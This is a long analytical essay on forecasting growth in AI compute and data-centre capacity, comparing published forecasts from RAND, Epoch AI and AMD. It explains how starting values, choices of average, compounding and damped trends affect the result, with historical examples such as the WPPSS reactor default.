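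JLL, a property-services company, forecasts that all data centre capacity, not just AI capacity, will grow from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030, according to Galileo Research's investor memo *The Compute Arms Race* (2026). The memo doesn't give a base year. Growth is 14 percent a year if the base is 2025 and 18 percent if it is 2026. ABI Research's start and end figures for data centre capacity imply a similar rate, 19.7 percent a year to 2035. Total capacity can grow this slowly while AI capacity grows quickly, because AI accounted for only about 30 of the 103 GW.

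The breadth of the category explains only part of the gap. If all other data centre capacity stayed at its 2025 level of 73 GW, JLL's total would leave 127 GW for AI in 2030, which is growth of 33 percent a year from 30 GW. RAND's 327 GW for AI alone is well above JLL's total for all data centres. Unless the two organisations define capacity very differently, at least one of the forecasts must be badly wrong.

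The International Energy Agency is also cautious. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple and considers the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely because of supply bottlenecks. If the tripling takes five years, electricity use grows about 25 percent a year.

### The starting value inside a growth rate

A forecast's CAGR depends on its starting value as much as on its final one, and estimates of AI's current power use differ widely. Growing from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to RAND's 327 GW in 2030 would take 61 percent a year. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) adds up the plans of individual companies and operators. Its published growth rate is the highest of the forecasts, but reaching 150 GW from the same 30 GW would take only 38 percent a year, one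 of the lowest rates.

S&P Global reports an August 2025 forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, that US AI power demand will rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. Over five years, that is growth of at least 58 percent a year. Nikita Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centre power requirements have been roughly doubling every year and that, if the trend continues, US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade.

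Capacity would reach 100 GW after five annual doublings only if it started at about 3 GW. But about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, and that share of 30 GW is about 22 GW. From 22 GW, five doublings would give roughly 700 GW, and reaching 100 GW in five years would take growth of only 36 percent a year. The higher base looks more plausible today because the 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, already have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW.

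An out-of-date starting value causes a similar error. Satariano and colleagues start with 20 million chips in mid-2026, but this is Epoch AI's figure, in H100e, for the end of 2025. Starting then adds six months of growth, so the same doubling time gives 320 million H100e at the end of 2028 instead of 200 million.

### The AI 2027 forecast against the count of chips

The first part of Dean's forecast, 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million sold by then. The definitions differ slightly, since Dean leaves out chips below roughly a quarter of an H100's performance and the Epoch AI database leaves out chips sold before 2022. The gap of 10 percent is in any case well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The forecast was too high only if it is compared with the number of chips already running, at 16 million or 12 million.

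By Epoch AI's figures, the close match at the end of 2025 results from two offsetting errors, with Dean starting from too large a stock and projecting too little growth. Dean had the stock growing 2.1x that year, from 8.5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which implies a starting stock of about 6.7 million. The match is therefore not evidence for 2.1x growth.

Dean projected 40 million H100e for the end of 2026. Epoch AI has not published a count for that date, but its other figures allow an estimate. Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100e, and Li found that computing capacity grew 2.6x over the following year. This gives about 31 million by mid-2026, including about 11 million sold in the first half of that year. If chipmakers sold the same number in the second half, the total would be 42 million. If sales kept growing 2.5x a year, it would be nearer 50 million.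 Dean's figure therefore looks slightly low, and capacity would only need to double in 2027 from the higher estimate to reach his 100 million.

AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, rates compute growth as mostly on pace in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), except possibly for the size of the largest training run. Progress across all the scenario's quantitative predictions was slower, at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

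Dean's power forecast was much less accurate. He projected that AI data centres would need 15 GW at the end of 2025, half of Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e, including power for the rest of the data centre, while 30 GW for 20 million H100e works out at 1,500 watts each. His projection for the end of 2026, 29 GW, is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

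## Choosing one rate from a range, with 70 percent as the example

The published forecasts in the previous section imply growth of anywhere from 14 to 151 percent a year. Someone who needs a single number for a spreadsheet may collect rates like these, drop the ones that look extreme and take a value from the middle of the rest. If the remaining rates run from 40 to 100 percent, the middle is 70 percent, and capacity grows 14.2-fold in five years. The reasoning has three premises:

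- The sources give a range of growth rates for the quantity in question.
- The true rate probably lies inside that range.
- Nobody has a good reason to favour either end, so the middle is the best single estimate.

Rates near 70 percent are also easy to find in print, but they don't necessarily confirm the result, because they can measure different things. RAND's projections imply growth of 69 percent a year in power, and Dean assumed about 65 percent for chip production, leaving out improvements in the chips.

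### What the ends of the range measure

Two growth rates form a useful range only if they describe the same thing. In November 2025, the chip designer AMD (2025) set a target of more than 80 percent annual growth in its data centre AI revenue. On the same day, it forecast growth of more than 40 percent a year for the AI data centre market, according to Wallstreetcn's *Dr. Lisa Su* (2025). The higher figure is AMD's goal for its own sales and assumes that its market share will rise, so the midpoint of a 40 to 80 percent range, 60 percent, describes neither AMD nor the market.

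The periods differ too. The market forecast runs to 2030, while AMD's target covers "the next three to five years". At 80 percent a year, revenue grows 5.8-fold in three years and 18.9-fold in five.

Mixing units causes a similar error. Suppose the 40 percent at the bottom of the range is growth in power and the 100 percent at the top is growth in computing speed. If efficiency improves 35 percent a year, 40 percent growth in power means 89 percent growth in computing speed. The range is then 89 to 100 percent, and its midpoint gives a five-year multiple of 28x instead of the 14.2x at 70 percent.

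Even when the units match, the midpoint depends entirely on the lowest and highest forecasts quoted. Take five forecasts of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 100 percent. The midpoint of the range is 70 percent, but the mean is 58 and the median is 50, and the median rate gives a five-year multiple of only 7.6x. Leaving out the highest forecast would cut the midpoint to 47.5 percent. Adding more forecasts doesn't solve this, because a new forecast can widen the range but never narrow it.

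A midpoint also doesn't show how wide the range is. Seventy percent is the midpoint of both 50 to 90 percent and 20 to 120 percent, but the first range gives five-year multiples of 7.6x to 24.8x and the second gives 2.5x to 51.5x. A writer who already has 70 percent in mind can fairly easily find one source above it and one below.

### Whether the truth lies inside

The spread of a set of forecasts measures how much the forecasters disagree, but their shared uncertainty can be much larger because many of them start from the same data. Several of the forecasts and commentaries on AI compute use Epoch AI's estimates, so five sources may provide only one independent estimate.

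A confidence interval is better than a list of quotations, but it can also be wrong, as Epoch AI's was for growth since 2022. At that interval's midpoint of 3.4x a year, sales would grow 454-fold in five years, more than four times as much as at Epoch AI's newer rate.

The premise also assumes that there is one "true rate", which is the case only if growth is constant. For the previous section's fading path without a floor, a range of 50 to 100 percent would contain the five-year CAGR but not the one-year or ten-year CAGR.

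### Where the middle is

Even if the two ends of the range are comparable and the true rate lies between 40 and 100 percent, the forecaster still has to decide what to average, and each choice gives a different midpoint.

| Quantity averaged | Calculation | Equivalent annual growth | Five-year multiple | Ten-year multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | (2.06 + 1.00)/2 = 1.53 years | 57% | 9.6x | 93x |
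| Growth factors, geometrically | √(1.4 × 2.0) = 1.673 | 67% | 13.1x | 172x |
| Annual rates | (40 + 100)/2 = 70 | 70% | 14.2x | 202x |
| Five-year multiples | (5.4 + 32)/2 = 18.7 | 80% | 18.7x | 349x |
| Ten-year multiples | (28.9 + 1,024)/2 = 526 | 87% | 22.9x | 526x |

Averaging log growth rates or orders of magnitude per year also gives the geometric average. A forecaster whose sources give doubling times of 12 and 25 months would probably settle on about 18 months, or 57 percent a year. Another forecaster who converted the same two figures to annual percentages would settle on 70 percent. The second forecaster's five-year multiple would be almost 50 percent larger, only because the growth rates were expressed differently.

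The choice of average matters here because the range is wide. For a range of 65 to 75 percent, averaging the doubling times, growth factors, annual rates or five-year multiples gives rates between 69.6 and 70.3 percent, so it makes little difference which average the forecaster used.

Not knowing the growth rate doesn't settle which one to choose, because two assumptions that both sound neutral contradict each other. If every rate between 40 and 100 percent is equally likely, capacity has a 50 percent chance of growing more than 14.2-fold in five years. If every doubling time in the corresponding range is equally likely, the chance is 29 percent.

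### Median and mean

The averages of future capacity come out higher because compounding is a *convex* function of the growth rate: its graph bends upwards, so each extra percentage point adds more than the one before. Raising the rate from 70 to 100 percent adds 17.8 to the five-year multiple. Lowering it from 70 to 40 percent takes away only 8.8. *Jensen's inequality* is the general rule. For any convex function f and uncertain quantity X,

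E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E means the average weighted by probability. The average of the possible outcomes is at least as large as the outcome at the average rate. Here the two sides are 18.7x and 14.2x.

A forecast with a full distribution makes the difference clearer. Suppose the log growth rate, k, has a normal distribution centred on ln 1.7 = 0.531 with a standard deviation, s, of 0.15. This puts 80 percent of the probability between about 40 and 106 percent a year, close to the range in the example. Suppose also that the rate stays the same every year, whatever it turns out to be. The logarithm of the multiple after T years is then kT, with a standard deviation of sT, and

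median multiple = e^(0.531T)

mean multiple = e^(0.531T + s²T²/2)

After five years, sT is 0.75. The median is 14.2x, and the mean is e^0.281, or 1.32, times the median, or 18.8x. The 90 percent range is about 4x to 49x. Capacity has only a 35 percent chance of exceeding the mean, because the few cases of very fast growth raise it so much.

The median growth rate gives the median five-year multiple and the median doubling time, because converting from one measure to another leaves half of the probability on each side. This is not generally true of means, so a forecaster who reports a mean has to say whether it is the mean rate, multiple or doubling time.

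### Errors that persist and errors that cancel

The large gap between mean and median depends on the error in the rate persisting from year to year. If the underlying rate is known to be 70 percent, but each year's log growth varies independently around ln 1.7, again with a standard deviation s of 0.15, good and bad years partly cancel. The standard deviation of total log growth over T years is then s√T, and the mean exceeds the median by a factor of only e^(s²T/2).

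| | Same error every year | Independent yearly shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Median after five years | 14.2x | 14.2x |
| Mean after five years | 18.8x | 15.0x |
| 90% range after five years | 4.1x to 49x | 8.2x to 25x |
| Median after ten years | 202x | 202x |
| Mean after ten years | 621x | 226x |
| 90% range after ten years | 17x to 2,380x | 92x to 440x |

Real forecasts contain both kinds of error. The timing of a chip launch can move sales from one year to the next, and much of that error cancels out. A mistake about how fast factories can expand, or how long buyers will keep increasing their budgets, affects every year in the same direction. Picking the wrong rate from a range is a persistent error because the forecaster applies that rate to every year. Adding independent shocks to the persistent error would widen the five-year range only slightly, to between 3.7x and 55x.

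### Weitzman's discount rates

Economists faced the same problem in *discounting*, the conversion of future costs and benefits into present values. Martin Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) argues that someone unsure of the discount rate should average the present values that result from each rate, not the rates themselves.

A payment of $1,000 due in 100 years has a present value of $370 at a discount rate of 1 percent and about $8 at 5 percent. If the two rates are equally likely, the average present value is $189. Discounting at the middle rate of 3 percent gives only $52. The single rate that produces $189 is 1.7 percent, and over longer periods it falls towards 1 percent, because the 5 percent case contributes almost nothing to the average.

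Weitzman applied the idea to real disagreement in *Gamma Discounting* (2001). He asked more than 2,000 economists what discount rate they would use for long-term projects such as climate policy, and their answers averaged about 4 percent. He used the answers to derive a schedule of rates that started at about 4 percent and fell to about 1 percent for effects more than 75 years away.

For compute growth, the argument works in the opposite direction. Faster growth produces more future capacity, so the fastest scenario increasingly dominates the average. If growth of 40 and 100 percent are equally likely, the constant rate that reproduces average capacity is 70 percent after one year, 80 after five, 87 after ten and 93 after twenty. Over longer periods it approaches 100 percent, the top of the range. As in Weitzman's case, this requires the uncertainty to persist.

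Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present values would make the discount rate rise over time towards the highest possible rate. He and Weitzman later reconciled the two results by accounting for how much an extra dollar is worth in each scenario. Carrying the argument over directly to compute capacity has a similar weakness, because averaging H100e counts an extra million as equally valuable whether the world has 100 million or 600 million. If the value of capacity rose with its logarithm, the appropriate average would be the geometric one, 67 percent. Choosing an average therefore requires some account of what the capacity is for.

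### Which number a decision needs

Someone who wants a single forecast that is equally likely to be too high or too low needs the median. The median is also the natural choice for forecasting when capacity will reach a given level. At the median rate in the example, capacity reaches ten times its starting level in 4.3 years.

The mean is the right figure when a gain or loss is proportional to capacity. A supplier that earns a fixed profit on every H100e in operation would calculate its expected profit from the mean of 18.8x. Using 14.2x would understate that profit by about a quarter, even though 14.2x is the better guess at how much capacity will grow.

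Neither may suit a grid planner. If each unit of shortage costs c and each unit of unused capacity costs u, the plan with the lowest average cost is to build enough to meet demand with probability c/(c + u). When a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, that means building for the 90th percentile of demand. If demand followed the distribution in the example, the planner would prepare for 37x growth in five years. Building for the midpoint would leave an even chance of running short.

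A regulator who wants rules in place before capacity has grown tenfold also needs the fast end of the distribution, because there is a one in ten chance of tenfold growth within 3.2 years, more than a year before the median date. A bank lending against a new chip factory would instead look at the slow end, using the 10th percentile of 5.4x to check whether the factory could still earn enough to repay the loan.

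### The case for the midpoint

The best argument for taking the middle of the range is that the method is simple enough for anyone to see how the forecaster arrived at 70 percent, change either end and recalculate. A complicated model may rely on a dozen weaker judgments that are harder to see, and its rate may be no more accurate.

There is also good evidence for averaging forecasts. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger used data on airline passengers to show that a combination of two forecasts can have smaller errors than either one alone. Part of the benefit is guaranteed by arithmetic. For forecasts f₁, f₂, …, fₙ with average f̄, and a true value y,

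(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, so it can never exceed that average. If the forecasts are 40 and 100 percent and the true rate is 60 percent, the individual squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000, and the variance is 900. The midpoint, 70 percent, therefore has a squared error of 100, smaller than that of either forecast.

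But the midpoint can still be less accurate than one of the forecasts. If the true rate were 150 percent, the midpoint would miss by 80 percentage points and the higher forecast by 50. The arithmetic also works on any scale, including doubling times and log growth rates, so it gives no reason to average percentages in particular. And it supports averaging all the forecasts, which is different from averaging only the lowest and highest.

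Averaging can also cancel errors, but only if the forecasts are wrong in different ways. Averaging ten unbiased forecasts with independent errors of equal size would cut the standard deviation of the error by 68 percent. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would fall by only 9 percent. Forecasts of AI compute share so much data that they are probably closer to the second case.

A midpoint can also look more precise than its sources. In a spreadsheet, a starting stock of 20 million H100e growing at 70 percent a year becomes 283,971,400 H100e after five years. Rates of 40 and 100 percent give 108 million and 640 million. Three rows, at 40, 67 and 100 percent, are as easy to check as one, and they let readers see how much the answer depends on the choice of rate.

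### AMD's 70 percent

A widely reported 70 percent growth rate came from AMD's forecasts for the market in AI accelerators, or AI chips. In June 2023, chief executive Lisa Su said the market would grow by over 50 percent a year, from about $30 billion that year to more than $150 billion in 2027 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). By December, AMD had raised its 2023 figure to $45 billion (Reuters, *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year*, 2023). It also raised its 2027 forecast to $400 billion and the growth rate to 70 percent (Zafar, *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*, 2023). For comparison, the entire chip industry had sales of $597 billion in 2022 (Bloomberg, *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast*, 2023).

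AMD has changed the forecast several times since. The last column of the table recalculates each rate from the endpoints.

| Date of forecast | Start | End | Stated growth a year | Growth implied by endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $30 billion, 2023 | $150 billion, 2027 | Over 50% | 50% |
| December 2023 | $45 billion, 2023 | $400 billion, 2027 | Over 70% | 73% |
| October 2024 | $45 billion, 2023 | $500 billion, 2028 | Over 60% | 62% |
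| November 2025 (wider market) | $200 billion, 2025 | $1 trillion, 2030 | Over 40% | 38% |
| July 2026 | $200 billion, 2025 | $1.4 trillion, 2030 | Over 45% | 48% |

The stated rates closely match the rates calculated from the endpoints, with small differences where AMD gave an end value as "more than" a round number. None is the midpoint of a range. In January 2024 an analyst asked Su how AMD had arrived at $400 billion. According to Insider Monkey's transcript, she replied that she didn't know how precise the figure was and described a forecast built from the number of chips, the memory and other content in each, rising prices, and customers' plans for training clusters. Such a forecast is a better basis for a rate than a midpoint because each part can turn out right or wrong separately, but it doesn't make the rate constant.

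The December 2023 revision raised the 2027 forecast by a factor of 2.67, the product of a 1.5-fold increase in the 2023 starting value and a 1.78-fold increase from faster growth. On a logarithmic scale, the new starting value accounts for 41 percent of the increase.

The rate probably dropped from 70 to 60 percent in October 2024 because AMD extended its forecast by a year, not because it had become more cautious. A month earlier, Su had said she still felt very good about $400 billion for 2027, in an interview transcribed by Goldman Sachs (2024). The new slide, in AMD's *Advancing AI 2024* (2024), added a forecast of $500 billion for 2028. If both figures held, the market would grow only 25 percent in the final year, which would lower the average rate. A constant-rate path between the new endpoints gives $309 billion for 2027, almost a quarter less than Su's figure. When AMD repeated the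 forecast in June 2025, Zuhair, in *AMD’s CEO Lisa Su Believes AI Data Center Accelerator Market Will Scale*, described 60 percent as a rate expected to hold steady, which the two endpoints can't establish.

In November 2025 AMD also changed what it was counting. CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* (2025) explains that the earlier $500 billion covered only accelerators, while the new figure of more than $1 trillion also included ordinary processors (CPUs) and networking chips. AMD's slides from July 2026 again count accelerators alone and list CPUs separately, at about $26 billion in 2025. Yet they value the 2025 accelerator market at about $200 billion, the same 2025 value that AMD had used in November for the AI data centre market.

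The rate has become harder to determine since then. CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* (2026) reports that in August AMD expected the accelerator market to grow more than 55 percent a year, to about $1.4 trillion by 2030. At 55 percent a year, a market of $200 billion in 2025 would reach $1.8 trillion by 2030. It would have to start at $156 billion to reach $1.4 trillion at that rate. In October, Su said the market would approach $1.5 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand* (2026). Reaching $1.5 trillion from the July starting value of $200 billion would require growth of 50 percent a year.

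AMD's later figures allow a rough test of the original 70 percent. Growth at that rate from $45 billion in 2023 gives $130 billion in 2025. AMD now puts the 2025 market at about $200 billion, 54 percent more. AMD may have changed its definition of the market in ways that aren't clear from its labels, but Epoch AI's separate estimates of spending on AI chips are close to AMD's figures for both years. AMD's figures imply growth of 111 percent a year, well above the 50 and 70 percent it forecast in 2023. An analyst who chose the midpoint of those forecasts, 60 percent, would have projected only $115 billion for 2025.

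The $400 billion forecast for 2027 may still turn out close, even though the market never grew at anything like a steady 70 percent. From $200 billion in 2025, the market needs to grow only 41 percent a year to reach $400 billion, and at the 48 percent implied by the July slides it would reach $436 billion. The original 70 percent rate gave too low a figure for 2025, and extending it to 2030 would give $1.85 trillion, which is too high if AMD's latest forecast of $1.5 trillion is right.

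## How well constant-rate forecasts have done

AMD's forecasts are a single case, and one could pick other cases to support almost any view of how long fast growth lasts. Researchers avoid this problem by *hindcasting* on large collections of data. They cut each series off at a past date, make the forecast that someone could have made then, and compare it with what happened. The main tests cover technology costs and ordinary business statistics, not AI hardware, which has too short a history.

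### Extending the past rate of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a method very close to extending a CAGR. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At each possible starting date, they took the average log change over the previous five years and projected it from the latest value, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

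Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year's log change is a fixed average, μ, plus a random shock with standard deviation s. Costs don't return to a trend line after a shock, so a bad year raises every later value. If μ̂ is the forecaster's estimate of μ, the forecast error τ years ahead is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ yearly shocks

An average of m yearly changes has a variance of s²/m. Multiplying the error in that average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², and the shocks add another τs², so

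error variance = s²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ²/m term comes from using the wrong growth rate every year, and the τ term comes from shocks that partly cancel. The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record (τ = m).

For a forecast five years ahead, the term in brackets is 5 + 25/4 = 11.25 with four past changes and 5 + 25/15 = 6.67 with 15. The error in the rate accounts for 56 percent of the variance in the first case and 25 percent in the second. The table gives the typical errors (one standard deviation) that the formula implies for s = 0.24, the value Farmer and Lafond estimated for transistor prices.

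| Years ahead | τ + τ²/m, 4 past changes | Typical error | τ + τ²/m, 15 past changes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.3x | 1.07 | 1.3x |
| 5 | 11.25 | 2.2x | 6.67 | 1.9x |
| 10 | 35 | 4.1x | 16.7 | 2.7x |

The table assumes that the forecaster knows s, but in practice s has to be estimated from the same few changes, and a short period of steady growth can make it look far too small. The expected squared error, measured against the estimated s², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.17 for 15 changes but 3 for four, which raises 11.25 to 33.75. The formula has no finite value for three changes, and three is all that Epoch AI's chip database supplies in year-end totals from 2022, when it begins, to 2025. Quarterly figures help with estimating s, but they don't make the average rate more certain, because it depends only on the endpoints.

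The forecasts' errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Unusually good years tended to follow one another, so the mean squared error was about twice what it would be with independent shocks, which makes the typical error about 40 percent larger than in the table. Longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 changes that Farmer and Lafond could test properly, and the gain was roughly what a constant underlying rate would produce. They found evidence that progress was slower than forecast only at horizons beyond 11 years.

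Farmer and Lafond's test is the best evidence in favour of constant-rate forecasting, but it makes the method look more accurate than it would be in real forecasting. They used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, which nobody could have done at the start. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. A straight line fitted to the 53 technologies gives s = 0.02 + 0.76 times the yearly log improvement. If that relation held for compute capacity growing 1.7x a year, s would be 0.42. With 15 past changes, the typical error after five years would be a factor of three, so a forecast of 14.2x would mean roughly 5x to 42x. The installed stock of chips probably changes more smoothly than prices do, because most of last year's chips are still in it, but compute has far less than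 15 years of comparable data.

### Moore's law and its rivals

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers also use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the constant-rate formula with five others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula to the data before a cut-off year, forecast the later costs, and repeated this for every possible cut-off.

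The main rival was Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft production. It makes cost depend on experience instead of time, with cost falling by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law uses yearly production instead, on the theory that savings come from large-scale production. The remaining formulas were a lagged version of Wright's law and two combinations.

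Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons. A formula by Nordhaus that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. For the other formulas, the square root of the log error rose by about 0.025 a year from a sizeable initial error. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

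Moore's and Wright's laws performed similarly because production of almost every technology also grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−at), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

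Moore's law and Wright's law would predict different costs if production slowed, which matters for forecasts that multiply chip output by chip efficiency. Suppose cumulative output doubles every year while the cost of a unit of computing falls 30 percent a year. If growth in cumulative output slowed to 25 percent, costs would still fall 30 percent a year under Moore's law, but only 11 percent under Wright's law. A forecaster who expects factories to expand more slowly but leaves the efficiency trend unchanged is therefore assuming Moore's law, and the hindcasts don't show whether that assumption is right.

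### Damped trends

Forecasters of sales and inventories have their own version of fading growth. A standard method, named after Charles Holt, estimates the current level of a series, S, and its current trend per period, B. The forecast h periods ahead is S + hB. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping parameter, φ, normally between 0 and 1:

forecast = S + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)B

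If φ is 0.9 and the trend is 10 units a period, the forecast rises by 9, then 8.1, then 7.3, and the total rise never exceeds 90. Fitting the method to a series with a steady trend gives a φ close to 1, while fitting it to an erratic series gives a lower value.

Gardner and McKenzie tested this on the 1,001 series of the first M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods organised by Spyros Makridakis. Damping reduced the mean error from 18.1 to 16.2 percent overall, and from 24.8 to 21.7 percent at 18 periods ahead, the longest horizon. The median error fell less, from 8.8 to 8.4 percent, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a few very bad forecasts.

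Results from later forecasting competitions also favoured damping. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the damped trend method to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition and found some damping in 84 or 70 percent of the series, depending on how they set the starting values. For annual series, the shares were 71 and 57 percent. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, listed damping trends and growth rates first among five principles, which they based partly on that competition's 100,000 series.

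The series in the first M-competition, which covered company and industry sales, economic statistics and population, are not much like AI compute. More than 600 of them were monthly, and for those a forecast 18 periods ahead reached only a year and a half. The undamped method in the 1985 test also projected a straight line rather than constant percentage growth. Even straight lines overshot, which is a reason to be wary of exponential forecasts, but the size of the improvement from damping doesn't carry over to compute.

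The most relevant part of the 1985 test is a sample of 20 yearly series, most with strong trends. The fitting procedure damped the trend in only about a fifth of them, and average accuracy hardly changed. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) recommends the damped trend as a benchmark for all business forecasts but accepts that it may forecast too little growth for strongly trending series.

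A version for percentage growth also exists. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, gives the formula, which applies the damping to the exponent. If R is the current growth factor,

forecast = S × R^(φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

With growth of 2.5x a year and φ = 0.8, capacity would multiply by 11.8 in five years and never by more than 39. This is almost the same as the fading path described earlier, but in yearly steps. *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* reports encouraging results for this method on the monthly M3 series.

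Damping can also represent uncertainty about when a trend will end, rather than a gradual fade. In Gardner and McKenzie's model, φ is the probability that the present trend continues for another period. A trend with φ = 0.8 lasts four more years on average and may then stop or change suddenly. The damped curve is smooth because it averages over the possible dates of that change.

Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales allow a small test on compute itself. Two forecasts start from each quarter in the table. The first assumes that sales will grow by the same factor over the next year as over the previous one. The second uses the square root of that factor, which halves the log growth rate. Castle and colleagues halve the trend in the same way in one of their simple benchmark methods. Sales are in thousands of H100e per quarter.

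| Forecast made in | Growth over previous year | Forecast at same rate | Forecast at half the log rate | Actual sales a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 3.0x | 633 | 366 | 682 |
| Q3 2023 | 4.6x | 1,590 | 738 | 832 |
| Q4 2023 | 5.8x | 2,630 | 1,088 | 1,238 |
| Q1 2024 | 6.2x | 3,544 | 1,423 | 1,699 |
| Q2 2024 | 3.2x | 2,194 | 1,223 | 1,897 |
| Q3 2024 | 2.4x | 2,018 | 1,296 | 2,373 |

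Each method is closer in three of the six forecasts. The constant rate misses by a factor of 1.5 on average and the halved rate by 1.4. The constant rate gives about twice the actual sales just after the surge, whereas the halved rate is too low every time. The six forecasts overlap and cover a single boom, so they can't show which method is better for compute. They suggest, however, that damping is most useful when the latest growth rate is far above earlier rates.

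### Why a plateau is hard to see coming

Damping is a general precaution, but a forecaster who replaces an exponential with a logistic curve makes the much more specific claim that growth will stop near a particular ceiling.

If capacity follows a logistic path and grows 2.5x a year when far below its ceiling, it is still growing at 2.28x a year when it reaches a tenth of the ceiling. At that point it is less than two and a half years from reaching half the ceiling. Random variation easily hides a slowdown that small. If the log growth rate varies by 0.24 from year to year, as it did for transistor prices, the slowdown is smaller than one ordinary fluctuation until capacity reaches 26 percent of the ceiling. Capacity is then about 14 months from half the ceiling, which is less time than it takes to build a large data centre.

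Epidemiologists ran into this problem with Covid-19. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's daily active cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, but the 95 percent range of its forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, and only 26 percent of the parameter values consistent with the data led to a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April. The government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the low probability of a peak may not have been a mistake.

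Better data wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers also generated noise-free case counts from their own model, with parameters that meant the epidemic was never controlled. A fit to the growth phase still left a wide range of possible outcomes, including a 3 percent chance that the epidemic would be controlled. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range.

Castro and colleagues also explain why a bending curve is weak evidence of a plateau. In their model, a lockdown that is too weak slows growth for a while, and the epidemic then settles into exponential growth at a lower rate. A successful lockdown produces the same early bend. Logistic and Gompertz curves can't represent the weak lockdown because they always level off, so fitting one assumes the plateau in advance.

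The slowdown in AI chip sales after 2023 is ambiguous in the same way. But compute forecasters, unlike epidemiologists, can look for the ceiling directly. Dean and the Europe 2031 team did this when they based the slowdowns they forecast on chip factory capacity and the supply of lithography machines.

### Five reactors and too much fibre

In the early 1970s, planners in the Pacific Northwest expected electricity demand to keep growing about 7 percent a year, doubling in a little over ten years. They had good reason to, since electricity use in the United States had grown at about that rate for decades. Based on such forecasts, the Washington Public Power Supply System, which built power plants for the region's public utilities, borrowed money for five nuclear reactors.

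The agency finished one of the reactors, in 1984. Growth in national electricity use had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, to 2 to 3 percent a year over the following decade. Demand nearly doubles in ten years at 7 percent annual growth but rises only 28 percent at 2.5 percent, so a forecast that assumed 7 percent would be 54 percent too high by the time a reactor ordered at the start was ready. The agency cancelled two reactors in 1982, and work on another two stopped and never resumed. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, at the time the largest municipal default in US history.

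Along with slow demand, the causes included years of construction delays, rising interest rates and an estimated cost for the five reactors that passed $20 billion. Farmer and Lafond note that experts' cost forecasts for US nuclear power as a whole were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Higher bills then gave customers another reason to use less electricity.

The planners had a long record with little variation, so the random-walk formula gives a narrow range of error. The formula can't allow for a change in energy prices larger than any in the record. A growth rate of 7 percent is low compared with those for compute, but the reactors took so long to build that the error had time to compound.

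Forecasters of Internet traffic made the opposite mistake, relying on a record that was too short. In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives and a US Commerce Department report repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.5x a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic had grown at close to that pace in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading to the public. By Odlyzko's estimates, US backbone networks carried about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 and 1,500 two years later, a doubling every 112 days.

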